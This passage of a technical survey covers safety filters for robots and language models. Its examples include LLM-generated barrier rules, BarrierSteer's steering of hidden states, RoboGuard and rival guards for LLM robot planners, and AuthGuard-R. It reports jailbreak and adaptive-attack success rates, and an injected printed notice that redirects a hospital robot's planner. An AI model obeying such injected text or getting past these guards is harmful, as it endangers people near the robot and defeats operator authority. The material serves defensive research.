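A filter can also prevent a collision but cause the task to fail. Hu and colleagues noticed that AEGIS sometimes lifts the gripper to heights that are rare in the VLA's training data, after which the VLA may behave erratically and never return to its goal. In Agarwal's tests on the original benchmark, the share of episodes that were safe but unsuccessful rose from 1.5% without a filter to 21.9% with five ellipsoids.

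*Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) studied this effect on a real arm that had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer. An obstacle always blocked the direct path. The paper tested π0.5 and a second VLA, GR00T N1.5, with a filter built like AEGIS. Each policy learned from 200 demonstrations per task. Of these, 50 were ordinary and the other 150 differed between versions. The table gives the share of 20 runs that were both safe and successful.

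| Additional demonstrations | Filter | π0.5, sponge | π0.5, drawer | GR00T, sponge | GR00T, drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary | Yes | 5% | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Varied paths, nothing in the way | Yes | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Several ways around an obstacle | Yes | 75% | 90% | 75% | 90% |

The filter prevented collisions in all 240 runs in the table where it was used. This is far better than AEGIS did on SafeLIBERO, probably because one conspicuous obstacle is easier to locate than one in a crowded scene. But with ordinary training, π0.5 completed only 5% of the tasks when the filter was on. Without the filter, it completed 30% and 45%, with a collision every time.

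The remedy is to show the policy more ways of doing the task, such as curved paths or paths shifted to one side, so that after a correction the arm is more likely to be somewhere the policy has seen before. Huang and colleagues prove a simple version of this idea. Adding varied demonstrations brings the training data closer to what the policy will encounter if their states resemble those under the filter more closely than the states in the ordinary demonstrations do. The proof concerns only the data, so it does not show that task success must improve. It also treats the states under the filter as fixed, although retraining the policy changes them.

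The experiments support the idea more strongly than the proof does. Training on varied paths helped even when the demonstrations contained no blocking obstacle, so the benefit did not depend on having seen the particular obstacle in training. The benefit also carried over between tasks. When Huang and colleagues trained π0.5 on 100 obstacle-avoiding demonstrations of the sponge task and 100 ordinary demonstrations of the drawer task, its rate of safe success on the drawer task rose from 5% to 65%.

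Another approach lets the filter only slow the robot down along its intended path. This keeps the policy in familiar states, but as Huang and colleagues point out, the robot cannot get past an obstacle that blocks the path.

Policies trained on better demonstrations still needed the filter. When Huang and colleagues removed it, the policies trained on varied paths avoided collisions in 80% of sponge runs, compared with 65% for those trained to go around obstacles. With unfamiliar obstacles, these rates fell to 50% and 35%.

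In *LIBERO-Safety*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested training without a filter on a much larger scale. Their benchmark has 75 tasks, including some in which the robot must avoid a human hand holding an object. They used a motion planner to generate 19,664 collision-free demonstrations and trained eight VLAs on them. π0.5 did best overall. In the hardest hand-avoidance tasks, it succeeded without any violation in 51.3% of trials and had collisions in 10.0%. With a tenth of the demonstrations, the collision rate was 12.7%, so ten times as much data reduced collisions by only about a fifth. A conventional planner with exact knowledge of the scene had no collisions and succeeded in 87% of trials.

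These collision rates cannot be compared with those on SafeLIBERO because the tasks and the training differ. On the new benchmark, π0.5 was sensitive to the placement of objects. In one group of tabletop tasks, rearranging the objects raised its collision rate from 2.7% to 6.3%, while introducing objects it had never seen raised it only to 3.3%. In many of the failed trials, the robot did not collide with anything but stopped, moved back and forth until time ran out, or picked up the wrong object.

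## When the language model writes the safety rule

A filter that only prevents collisions will let a robot arm carry an open cup of water over a laptop. People state rules against such things in ordinary language, or leave them unstated because they seem obvious. Some researchers therefore have a language model translate an instruction, or its own general knowledge, into the function h that the filter enforces, so the filter also enforces any mistakes the model makes.

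### From a sentence to a forbidden region

In *From Words to Safety*, Feng, Zhang and Bansal (2025) built such a system for a wheeled robot. The system turns an instruction into motion in four steps.

1. GPT-4o reads the instruction and fills in a short form with the type of rule, the object it concerns, a buffer distance, and limits on speed and turning rate. "Move slowly near the sofa" might become a limit of 0.3 m/s around the object "sofa".
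2. Software finds the object in the camera images. One vision model recognises objects from words but outlines them roughly, and another draws accurate outlines without knowing the names. The software keeps the accurate outlines that overlap enough with the rough ones, and uses depth measurements to place the object on a floor map.
3. Each rule becomes a margin. For a no-go area, the margin is the distance to the area minus the buffer. For a speed limit, it is the limit minus the current speed. For a vague warning such as "be extra careful near stairs", it is the larger of the two, so the robot must either keep away or go slowly. The overall margin l(x) is the smallest of these margins and the ordinary distance to obstacles.
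4. The filter simulates 50 random command sequences, keeps the one whose lowest margin is highest, and searches again around it. If the nominal command's own predicted margin exceeds 0.25, the filter lets it through. Otherwise it switches to the safest sequence it found.

The fourth step approximates the value function V of the racing filter over a short horizon. Feng and colleagues state that this step does not formally guarantee continued safety, because the horizon is finite and a random search can miss a safe sequence. They argue that the lack of a guarantee rarely matters for a slow robot that can stop within a few steps.

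They tested the system in simulated homes and gardens, with five trials per instruction. The table compares it with a filter that only prevents collisions.

| Instruction | Trials | Rule obeyed, collision filter | Rule obeyed, language filter | Goal reached safely, language filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not pass beneath something | 25 | 80% | 100% | 92% |
| Keep a distance | 10 | 0% | 100% | 80% |
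| Go slowly near something | 30 | 17% | 93% | 90% |
| Two rules combined | 15 | 33% | 93% | 73% |
| Vague warning | 10 | 0% | 100% | 60% |

The robot also stayed out of no-go areas, such as a swimming pool, in all 20 trials, compared with 25% of trials with the collision filter. But the simulated sensors were perfect, and the robot's route planner received the same forbidden regions as the filter. Most commands probably complied with the rule before they reached the filter, so the trials provide little evidence about a controller whose commands would often break it.

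In a test of the translation alone, GPT-4o received 12 instructions five times each. It produced a correct form in 52 of the 60 attempts and asked for clarification in the other eight, so it never produced a wrong rule. But 12 instructions are so few that even a model that translates all of them correctly could mistranslate up to 22% of similar instructions, at the 95% confidence level.

A real robot in a cluttered office was told "Don't go under the standing desk". It took a shortcut under the desk with the collision filter but went around it with the language filter.

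### Rules that nobody has to state

The system in Brunke, Zhang and colleagues' *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* maps the objects around a robot arm and, without waiting for an instruction, queries GPT-4o about each one, given what the arm is holding. When the arm is holding a cup of water and the object is a laptop, GPT-4o's output is that "above" is an unsafe position, that the arm should approach with caution, and that the gripper should not rotate freely.

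To turn "above" into a barrier, the software copies the laptop's measured points upwards, beyond the arm's reach, and fits a smooth closed surface around the original points and the copy. A function g equals 1 on this surface and is larger outside it, so h = g − 1 is positive wherever the gripper is allowed to go. A quadratic program then corrects the arm's joint speeds 45 times a second, subject to this barrier and others for collisions and joint limits.

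"Caution" lowers the limit on how fast h may fall. Suppose the forbidden column is 40 cm wide and the gripper is x metres from its centre, so that in this direction h = (x/0.2)² − 1. In one demonstration, the ordinary condition was ḣ ≥ −h² and the cautious one was ḣ ≥ −h²/4. At x = 0.3, 10 cm from the edge, the gripper may approach at up to 10 cm/s, or 2.6 cm/s with caution. At x = 0.25, 5 cm from the edge, the limits are 2.5 and 0.6 cm/s.

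The rule against tilting is weaker because it is only a penalty in the quadratic program, balanced against following the operator's command. The typical rotation speed was 75% lower with a cup of water than with a dry sponge, but the barrier theorem does not rule out an operator slowly emptying the cup.

In 40 trajectories with a person steering the real arm, the semantic filter allowed no barrier violations. With a collision filter alone, a cup of water near a laptop and books was in a forbidden position 42% of the time. In a kitchen, the semantic filter also stopped learned policies from putting a metal cup in a microwave or a spray can on a stove. A barrier on positions can prevent such accidents once the system has marked the inside of the microwave as forbidden for the metal cup.

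Brunke and colleagues measured the translation separately, on a set of more than 50 rules.

| Way of asking GPT-4o | Generated rules that were correct | Correct rules that it found |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in one prompt | 29% | 78% |
| One question per prompt | 60% | 99% |

When asked separate questions, the model missed almost none of the necessary rules, but four in ten of the rules it generated were unnecessary. Unnecessary rules are better than missing ones because they only restrict the arm more than needed. But the researchers adjusted the prompt until it did well enough on their validation data, so the model may miss more rules in an unfamiliar kitchen.

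### The rule as written

The researchers counted violations of the rules the system had generated, so the 40 trajectories without a violation do not show that the arm behaved sensibly. If GPT-4o had left the laptop out of those rules, moving a cup over it would not have counted as a violation.

Forward invariance holds for the rule as written, which may not be the rule anyone meant. If the vision software labels a laptop as a book, the filter enforces the rules for a book. If the language model translates "be quiet around the bed" into a speed limit, the robot approaches the bed slowly but may still beep.

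Errors can also occur after a correct translation. Feng and colleagues' published formula for vague warnings subtracts the buffer distance from the speed margin as well as from the distance. With a 1 m buffer and a 0.3 m/s speed limit, even a stationary robot inside the zone has a speed margin of only 0.3, and subtracting 1 makes it negative. Software that followed the formula literally would turn a "go slowly" zone into a no-go zone.

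A computer can check a barrier against known equations, but it can't check whether a rule about laptops matches what people want, because nobody has written down what people want in a form that the computer can compare with the rule.

The timing of a new rule also matters, because the theorem requires the machine to start inside the safe set. Suppose the car from the earlier example is 43 m from the wall at 20 m/s, so h is 3 m. If the passenger now asks it to stay at least 5 m from the wall, h drops to −2 m at once. The car can still avoid hitting the wall, but it is too late to stay 5 m away.

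### Treating the mistake as a disturbance

Du and Chan's stability template, mentioned earlier, treats a language model's mistakes as a disturbance. If θ stands for the parameters that the model sets, such as a target, a limit or a constraint, then

θ = θ* + e, with P(‖e‖ > r) ≤ β(r),

where θ* is the ideal choice, e is the model's error, and β(r) limits the probability of an error larger than r. If the controller's output κ changes by at most L for each unit of change in θ, then

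‖Δκ‖ ≤ L‖e‖.

The Lipschitz step turns an error in the language model's output into a disturbance of the command, and input-to-state stability already bounds the effect of such disturbances.

The idea is reasonable for a number such as a buffer distance. If the car should stop 5 m from the wall but the model sets the buffer to 3 m, the car stops 2 m too close, so the harm is proportional to the error. But even here, no single L covers the whole approach. With a gain of 0.5 per second, each metre of buffer changes the filter's limit on acceleration by 2.5/v m/s², where v is the car's speed in m/s, and this ratio grows without bound as the car slows down. The 2 m error changes the limit by 0.25 m/s² at 20 m/s, but by 5 m/s² at 1 m/s, which is the car's maximum braking.

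Other mistakes by the model, such as leaving out the rule about the laptop or applying it to the wrong object, have no clear size ‖e‖. A small change in the wording can switch the rule on or off, which makes the command jump, so no finite L exists.

A more serious problem is that β depends on who chooses the prompt. Suppose engineers test 10,000 ordinary requests and the buffer is wrong by more than 2 m in ten of them. They might reasonably estimate β(2) at about 0.1%. As with other probabilistic guarantees, an attacker who finds one of those ten requests can send it every time. A bound that covers the attacker must hold for the worst prompt,

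max over prompts p of P(‖e‖ > r | p) ≤ β(r),

and testing ordinary requests does not establish it. For a model that a clever prompt can reliably mislead, the left-hand side is close to 1.

Du and Chan acknowledge that nobody can yet bound the error in general, even without an attacker, and they call finding such a bound the most important open theoretical problem in the field. A model can assign high probability to a wrong answer, so its output probabilities do not give the error rate. One candidate for a bound is conformal prediction, which calibrates the error on past cases, but its usual guarantee requires new cases to resemble the old ones. Du and Chan also warn that attackers can manipulate the model's inputs, training data and stored memory, so they recommend a runtime filter. The filter protects the machine only if the attacker's text cannot change the rules it enforces.

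### Letting language add rules but not remove them

The simplest protection is to keep a fixed rule that no instruction can change. In Feng and colleagues' system, the robot may never collide with anything, and language can only add restrictions. The safe set is the overlap of a fixed set and a set derived from language, so even a malicious instruction cannot make a collision count as safe. Such an instruction can still make the robot useless by forbidding the whole floor. The design also rules out legitimate exceptions, such as permission to push a lightweight curtain aside.

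The way the filter scores motions can undo this protection. Feng and colleagues combine all the rules into one score, the smallest margin over the whole predicted motion, including the present moment. Suppose someone forbids an area while the robot is already 1 m inside it. The score is then at most −1 whatever the robot does next. A motion that ends 10 cm inside a wall has a margin of −0.1 there, which doesn't lower the score, so it can score the same as a motion that leaves the area safely.

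When the collision rule and the language model's rule conflict, the controller should relax only the language model's rule and keep the collision rule as a separate hard constraint. Brunke and colleagues' quadratic program separates the constraints but treats the language model's spatial rules as equally hard, so it can have no solution when they conflict with the collision rule.

### Checking the numbers against fixed limits

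A language model can also set a controller's parameters, while ordinary software limits the values it may choose. *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to a simulated car on roads that may be icy. Given a remark such as "the road seems dry, drive fast", the model picks four numbers from short lists. It sets how far the car may stray from the lane's centre (3, 5 or 10 m) and an initial estimate of the road's friction (0.3, 0.5 or 0.9). It also sets the uncertainty of that estimate and the noise in later friction measurements, each either 0.05 or 0.3.

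A conventional controller then estimates p, the probability that the car will stay within its limit over a fixed period ahead. It applies a barrier condition to p instead of to the car's position:

(expected change in p per unit of time) ≥ −a(p − p_min), with a between 0 and 1.

If p starts above p_min and the condition always holds, the expected value of p never falls below p_min. But the controller computes p from its current belief about friction. If the user's remark makes that belief wrong, the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply to the actual road until measurements correct the belief.

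In simulation, users told five language models that an icy road was dry. The road's true friction coefficient was 0.3 to 0.4, but the models' initial estimates averaged between 0.82 and 0.90. Measurements quickly brought the estimate down to about 0.35, and the car stayed within 3 m of the lane's centre 94% to 100% of the time. Two other controllers, also set up by language models that had received the false remark, kept the car within that distance 19% to 78% of the time.

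Limiting each number separately does not make every combination safe. Suppose the model sets the estimate to 0.9 when the true value is 0.35, and treat the uncertainty and the measurement noise as standard deviations. If both are 0.05, the first measurement moves the estimate halfway to the true value. If the noise is 0.3 instead, moving it that far takes 36 measurements. At five measurements a second, a car moving at 8 m/s travels almost 60 m in that time. The list also lets the car stray 10 m from the centre of its lane, which on most roads is off the road or in oncoming traffic.

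An engineer therefore has to test the worst combination on the list, and ordinary code has to enforce the list. The published procedure puts the list only in the prompt, which a user's text might override.

The checks can be too weak. Wang and colleagues also let language models write the barrier function for the lane, provided it is not negative at the centre and not positive at either limit. One of their printed examples is exp(−|y|/y_max) − 1, where y is the distance from the centre. It meets the condition but is negative everywhere except at the centre, so no real car could keep it from going negative. This may be a misprint, but checking the centre and the two limits would not have caught it.

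### Asking again, or asking a person

Brunke and colleagues ask the model the same question several times and take the majority answer. If each answer were independently wrong 10% of the time, a majority of three would be wrong 2.8% of the time. Voting helps with random mistakes, but a misleading prompt can make all three answers wrong in the same way.

Feng and colleagues' system prompts the user to clarify an instruction only when its language model detects an ambiguity. A stricter design would show a person every new rule for confirmation before it takes effect, for example as a shaded area on a map with its speed limit. The person could then see that the system had picked the wrong bed. Confirmation does not help if the attacker is the person confirming, or if the vision software later loses track of the bed.

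Each of these safeguards covers one rule at a time. Rules about the order of actions in a whole plan need temporal logic.

### When the machine is the language model

The same mathematics can filter what a language model writes. As the model generates text, each of its layers represents the text so far as a list of numbers called the hidden state. In *Barrier Steering*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks as classifiers to distinguish hidden states in harmful responses from those in harmless ones. Their method, BarrierSteer, uses the classifier's score as the barrier h, so the safe set consists of the hidden states that the classifier has learned to label harmless.

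Let z be the hidden state after the latest word or word fragment, called a token. If h(z) is negative, the filter replaces the last change in the hidden state with the nearest change u that satisfies

∇h(z)·u ≥ −αh(z).

This has an explicit solution, which took 2.4 milliseconds per corrected token on the smallest model tested. If there are several classifiers, such as ones for different kinds of harm, the filter combines their scores into one smooth function that never exceeds the lowest score.

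The theorem assumes that the filter can move the hidden state freely, and it holds only for small steps. Outside the safe set, it guarantees that the violation shrinks exponentially. With the α of 0.01 used in the main tests, the violation shrinks by about 1% per token and takes about 69 tokens to halve. The case for using the filter in practice therefore depends on experiments. The table gives the share of attacks that produced harmful text.

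| Model | Known attacks, no filter | Known attacks, BarrierSteer | Adaptive attack, no filter | Adaptive attack, BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% | 0.0% | 70% | 53% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% | 0.8% | 74% | 20% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% | 1.3% | 72% | 2% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% | 0.7% | 62% | 25% |

The known attacks used the same nine methods that produced the training data, but with different harmful requests. The adaptive attack searched for prompts that worked against the defended model. BarrierSteer stopped almost all of the known attacks, but the adaptive attack still succeeded more than half the time on Gemma. As with the error bound β, a low failure rate on one set of prompts did not hold for prompts chosen to cause failures.

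Raising α to 1, which strengthens the correction, cut the adaptive attack's success rate on Qwen2-1.5B to 3% but raised the refusal rate on harmless prompts from 29% to 77%. Even at the default setting, Qwen's score on a test of school mathematics fell from 25% to 13%, although the paper describes that setting as preserving the models' abilities.

Tran and colleagues say their guarantees depend on whether the classifier captures the intended property. They also say the guarantees apply to hidden states and are not "strict worst-case guarantees for generated text".

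### Keeping a distance from the classifier's boundary

If the classifier is slightly wrong, text just inside its boundary may already be harmful. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, therefore keep the text a set distance inside. Their h is a threshold minus a toxicity classifier's score, and they require h to stay above a margin m. They use a function that grows without limit as h falls towards m,

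W(h) = log(h/(h − m)),

and require Ẇ ≤ −b(W(h) − W(h_c)), where h_c is a target above the margin and b sets the speed of recovery.

In the paper's example, m = 0.1, h_c = 0.3 and b = 2. At h = 0.4, the filter lets h fall at up to 0.28 per unit of time. At h = 0.2, it requires h to rise at 0.12 or more, whereas an ordinary barrier with a gain of 1 would let h fall at up to 0.2. The theorem guarantees that h never drops below its starting value or h_c, whichever is lower.

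The margin is useful when the filter works with a smooth approximation of the real classifier. If the two never differ by more than η, the real score keeps a margin of at least m − η. An ordinary barrier built on h − m would also keep h above m, but the new condition adds a push back towards h_c.

The test used a toy model with two tokens, each a point on a circle. In 150 runs, the median closest approach to the boundary was 0.34 with the new filter and 0.08 with an ordinary filter with no margin. No run crossed the boundary, but 1.3% of the runs with the new filter violated the margin, even without disturbance. Singh and colleagues suggest that this happened because the filter updated at intervals, while the theorem assumes continuous correction.

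The paper does not claim that its result covers a deployed language model. Its equations treat the network's layers as continuous time and leave out the random choice of each word. The result also requires a filter that can make corrections of any size.

The bound η is the guarantee's weak point against an attacker. An engineer may be able to bound the difference between two classifiers, but nobody has bounded the difference between a classifier's score and actual harm. An attacker can search for text where that difference is large. The theorem also excludes prompts that start inside the margin or approach it too quickly. An attacker who writes the prompt can try to produce one of these, and the paper does not specify how to handle them.

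## A guard that checks a language model's plans

A collision filter below the planner would not stop a robot from parking in front of an emergency exit, because each motion on the way there is safe. The danger is in the plan, which a language model now writes in many robots. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues, 2026) surveys research showing that attackers can make such planners produce harmful plans.

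Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) present RoboGuard in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*. RoboGuard checks each plan before the robot carries it out. They assume that someone may have manipulated the planner, so they treat the plan as the untrusted input.

### Rules about order

RoboGuard checks plans against rules in linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation for statements about sequences of events. LTL adds a few symbols to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". The two most useful are G, for "always", and F, for "now or at some later point". One simple rule is

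G ¬goto(construction_area),

which means that the robot never drives to the construction area. Another is

G (goto(fire_exit) → F ¬goto(fire_exit)),

which means that whenever the robot drives to the fire exit, it later does something else. The robot may inspect the exit but should not stay there.

To check a plan, software turns each formula into an automaton, a machine with a finite number of states that reads the plan one action at a time. The automaton for the fire exit rule has two states, "clear" and "at the exit". Driving to the exit puts it in the second state, and driving anywhere else returns it to the first. A plan passes if the automaton finishes in "clear", so "exit, then lobby" passes and "lobby, then exit" fails. Both plans visit the same places, so a barrier function on the robot's position could not distinguish them.

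### Two models, one of them shielded

Before the robot starts, its designer gives RoboGuard a description of the robot's commands and some safety rules written in ordinary language. In the main experiments, the rules were to respect privacy, avoid physically harming anyone, and avoid hazardous areas. While the robot operates, mapping software keeps a graph of the places and objects it has found.

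A separate language model then applies each rule to the current map and writes the LTL formulas. For example, if the map shows a person beside a place, the model might write a formula that forbids driving there. The model never receives the user's text, so a manipulative request cannot reach it directly.

Ordinary software then checks the plan against the formulas. In principle, it returns the plan that satisfies the formulas and is closest to the request, much as a barrier filter returns the closest safe command. The published algorithm is cruder. It returns the plan unchanged if the plan satisfies every formula, and otherwise returns only the formulas. Because the formulas are prohibitions, the robot can obey them by standing still. If one step is harmful, the user therefore loses the harmless steps too, unless the planner tries again.

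RoboGuard repeats the check as the map grows. In one test, the planner had instructions to run into a person, but nobody was on the map yet, so RoboGuard allowed the robot to explore. Once the mapping software added a person, the separate model wrote a formula that stopped the robot from driving towards them.

### What the designers found

Ravichandran and colleagues used GPT-4o as both the planner and the separate model. They wrote ten versions of each of seven harmful requests and tried each one on three types of randomised map, for 210 trials per condition. The table gives the share of trials in which the robot would have carried out an unsafe plan.

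| Condition | No guard | RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, stated openly | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Manipulated planner, simpler attack | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| Manipulated planner, stronger attack | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Stronger attack, guard's decisions known | – | 2.5% |
| Guard's decisions and map known | – | 2.9% |
| Guard's decisions and formulas known | – | 3.8% |
| All of these known | – | 5.2% |

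The robot completed every harmless task, such as finding a lost computer or counting chairs, with and without the guard.

Knowing about the guard helped the attacker only slightly, but each attack had just five rounds to improve, and a real attacker might keep going. If every attempt had an independent 5.2% chance of success, 13 attempts would give an even chance of at least one success.

The researchers also tested RoboGuard on a Clearpath Jackal, a small four-wheeled robot that built its own map with a depth camera and a lidar. The stronger attack succeeded on all 35 harmful requests without the guard and on none with it. Zero successes in 35 requests is consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a true success rate of up to about 8%.

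### What the theorem covers

The theorem guarantees that every plan RoboGuard passes will satisfy the formulas, whatever the planner proposed. The proof does not depend on the source of the proposal, just as it does not for barrier functions.

The theorem does not guarantee that the formulas match what the designer meant by the rules, and Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that safety depends on this match. In the office building, 4.3% of attacks succeeded when the separate model reasoned step by step before writing the formulas, and 12.8% when it did not. When it did not reason step by step and its output was also more random, 25.7% succeeded.

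A formula can look sensible and still allow what it was meant to prevent. The fire exit rule above follows a pattern that RoboGuard's instructions recommend to the model. Read literally, it also accepts the plan "drive to the exit, then report back", because reporting back is not driving to the exit. The robot could then stay in front of the exit. A better formula would require the robot to drive somewhere else afterwards.

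The construction area rule has a similar gap. The robot's "goto" command itself finds the most efficient route to a destination. The formula rules out the construction area as a destination, but a trip to the office might still pass through it unless the route planner also receives the rule.

The theorem does not cover the map either. If the map leaves out a person, nothing in it would prompt the model to write a formula to protect them. The shielding is also limited because the separate model has to read the map. Anyone who can alter the map may therefore be able to alter the formulas.

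### Harder tests by other researchers

Three other groups have tested RoboGuard, and all found more failures than its designers did. Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*, repeated the original benchmark and found that 5.7% of attacks succeeded, or 10% when the attacker could see the guard's internal workings.

They also wrote 97 longer instructions, most of which combined harmless tasks with a hazardous one. RoboGuard let the harmful part through in 9.3% of cases. It handled only 16.5% correctly, which usually meant refusing the harmful part and completing the rest. Every harmful plan that passed did so because of a wrong formula. In one case, the instruction would have left an oven running with its door open. The model wrote a formula that forbade switching the oven off, when it should have forbidden switching it on.

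Taheri and colleagues' own system, RuleGraph, splits an instruction into parts, discards the harmful ones and plans for the rest. Language models check the result at several points. RuleGraph let no harmful plans through and handled 83.5% of the long instructions correctly. It has no theorem like RoboGuard's, because language models make the safety judgements throughout, but in this test better rules mattered more than a proof that the robot would follow them.

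*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) found that RoboGuard accepted 39% of unsafe commands and only 74.7% of safe ones. In a simulator, RoboGuard also authorised 28 of 30 hazardous tasks in which the danger came from a combination of harmless things, from missing information or from the state in which the robot left the room. For example, a request to bring someone a bottle breaks no obvious rule, but the bottle's contents may be unknown.

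Obi and colleagues' alternative, SafeGate, can accept a command, reject it or ask a person to clarify it. It accepted none of the 100 unsafe commands and 92.8% of the safe ones. The comparison may favour SafeGate, since the same team developed the benchmark and wrote its initial library of hazards. SafeGate asked for clarification on only 28% of the commands the researchers had deliberately made ambiguous.

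*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison and tested six guards in a household simulator. With GPT-4o as the planner, attacks led to the harmful outcome in 47.7% of episodes without a guard and 23.9% with RoboGuard. RoboGuard did not intervene in 82% of the unsafe episodes. On harmless tasks, it added 7.6 seconds of checking per episode, and episodes took 2.8 times as long overall.

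Part of the difference from the original results is probably due to the change of robot. The Jackal could only drive, look and report, while the household robot could also pick things up and switch them on, so the formulas had to cover many more dangers. Stricter guards blocked too much. RoboSafe, for example, reduced harmful outcomes to 5.8% but also blocked 91% of harmless instructions.

### A shield computed in advance

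If the weak point is a language model that writes formulas on the spot, one solution is to have engineers write them beforehand. Rodríguez and Sánchez (2026), in *SafeTap*, do this for a simulated four-legged robot. A language model still turns spoken-style commands such as "trot slowly and turn left" into settings for gait, speed and posture. But the guard, called a shield, contains no language model. Typical rules are

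G (terrain = slippery → speed ≤ 3) and G (battery < 2 → no jumping),

where speed and battery level are on scales from 0 to 15.

Software computes the shield by solving a game. At each step, the environment sets the sensor readings, such as terrain, slope and battery level, and the shield then issues a command. The software searches for a strategy that satisfies the formulas for every possible sequence of readings. The game resembles the one behind the Isaacs equation, but it has a finite number of moves, so a computer can solve it exactly if the problem is small enough.

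Solving the game in advance also reveals contradictions between rules. Suppose one rule requires the robot to stop on slippery ground and another forbids stopping on steep slopes. On a slippery, steep slope no command obeys both, so the software reports that no shield exists. The engineer can then fix the rules before anyone uses the robot. If RoboGuard's model wrote contradictory formulas, the published algorithm would reject every plan.

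The finished shield is a table of states and transitions. Its states can record past events, which allows rules such as "stop if the robot has been slipping for several steps". The shield leaves a command unchanged if it keeps the robot within the rules, and otherwise replaces it. This takes about 0.1 milliseconds, while RoboGuard takes several seconds per episode.

Rodríguez and Sánchez ran 120 scenarios of 20 simulated seconds on each of four robot designs. Without the shield, there were 495 violations when a person gave the commands and 560 when a language model did. With the shield, there were none. Like Brunke and colleagues, they counted violations of the guard's own rules, so the result does not show that the rules would keep a real robot from falling.

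When the planner received an explanation of each correction, it repeated unsafe proposals 59% less often. The shield corrected the remaining unsafe proposals, so safety did not depend on this reduction.

Because the shield does not use a language model, its vocabulary is fixed. It distinguishes four types of terrain and cannot represent privacy, ovens or fire exits, so it cannot adapt its rules to a new building in the way RoboGuard is designed to. Like the filters in earlier sections, it also relies on correct sensor readings. Rodríguez and Sánchez have not yet tested the shield on a physical robot.

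### Safe plans that nobody authorised

RoboGuard's separate model never receives the user's request, which protects the model from manipulation but also prevents the guard from checking whether the plan matches the request. A plan can also satisfy every safety formula even if the person who requested it has no authority over the robot.

*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, September 2026) gives the example of a hospital robot that has to take medicine from the pharmacy to Nurse Station 101. On the way, its camera picks up a printed notice saying that Station 101 is closed and that all packages should go to Station 103. The planner changes the destination to Station 103. The new route is free of collisions and the robot keeps to its speed limit, so a safety guard would allow it. But the operator authorised a delivery to Station 101, and nobody knows who put up the notice.

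AuthGuard-R adds a check on authority. Before the robot starts, software turns the operator's request into a precise list of what the mission allows, including the robot, actions, objects, places, numerical limits and expiry time. The operator confirms the list and digitally signs it with a secret key the planner does not have. If Station 101 really is closed, the operator can sign a new mission.

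The system also labels each piece of information with its source. Text from a camera can inform the planner that a door is closed, but it cannot change the destination. Let Π(s, t) be the set of actions that the signed mission allows in state s at time t. The robot carries out an action a only if

a ∈ Π(s, t) and the safety guard accepts a in state s.

Chepuri and Srivastava prove that an attacker who completely controls the planner has only a negligible probability of getting an unauthorised action past the check. The attacker would have to forge a signature or find two missions with the same digital fingerprint, and standard cryptography makes both infeasible. If the safety guard is also correct, every action the robot takes is authorised and safe, as the two checks define those terms.

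The proof assumes that the software checks the list correctly and that an attacker cannot tamper with it or steal the operator's key. It also assumes an accurate estimate of the robot's state. If the robot confuses Station 103 with Station 101, the check can approve a delivery to the wrong place. And if the operator signs the wrong destination, AuthGuard-R will enforce it.

The tests so far are small. Chepuri and Srivastava wrote 11 unauthorised actions that were physically safe. A safety check alone accepted all 11, as intended, while the two checks together rejected all 11 and accepted seven legitimate actions. They then tried to redirect two language models in 240 trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 proposed an unauthorised action in 23 of 120 trials and Qwen2.5 7B in 86 of 120. AuthGuard-R rejected all 109 of these actions. The attacks were variations on six types, so the result is weaker evidence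 than 109 rejections from unrelated attacks would be.

In an earlier run, the check failed because the signed mission left out a condition. The robot was supposed to return to base only if its battery was low. Without that condition, AuthGuard-R accepted an unnecessary return to base, but it rejected the same action once the researchers added the condition. They have not yet tested the system in a robot simulator, on a physical robot or together with RoboGuard.

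Neither check ensures that the medicine arrives. A false notice can no longer send the robot to Station 103, but it may still leave the robot waiting in the corridor for new instructions.

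## A drone whose sensors are lying

A safety filter can approve dangerous commands if its estimate of the machine's state is wrong. Most safety filters assume the estimate is exact, according to *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026).

In *Secure Safety Filter*, Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025) built a filter for a small four-rotor drone. The filter is designed for situations where an attacker may control some of the sensor readings, and it does not have to identify which ones.

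### Why an attacker's error is not noise

Engineers can measure how far a camera misjudges an obstacle's position, or how far a truck's brakes fall short, and add a margin. But an error that an attacker introduces need not be small or random, and it may be largest when the machine is closest to danger.

Stafström, Arnström and colleagues (2026), in *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks*, calculated how much a sensor attack can increase the estimation error in a simulated system with two state variables. An alarm goes off when the readings differ too much from the model's predictions, and its threshold is just high enough that ordinary noise never triggers it. Under ordinary noise, the error in each variable stays below 1.22. If an attacker controls all the sensors but has to avoid the alarm, the bound is 19.37, about 16 times as large. A barrier filter with a margin for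 the smaller error kept the system safe under noise but not under attack. A margin for the larger error kept the system safe in both cases, but the system had to stay much further from the edge of the safe set.

A lower alarm threshold would limit the attacker more but cause more false alarms. If the system is unstable without feedback, the attacker can make the error grow indefinitely without triggering the alarm.

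Another approach is to redesign the controller. *Plant Equivalent Controller Realizations for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) rewrites a controller so that it behaves the same in normal operation, but undetected false data cannot push the system as far. The method minimizes the set of reachable states but does not yet keep the system inside a chosen safe set.

### Comparing the sensors

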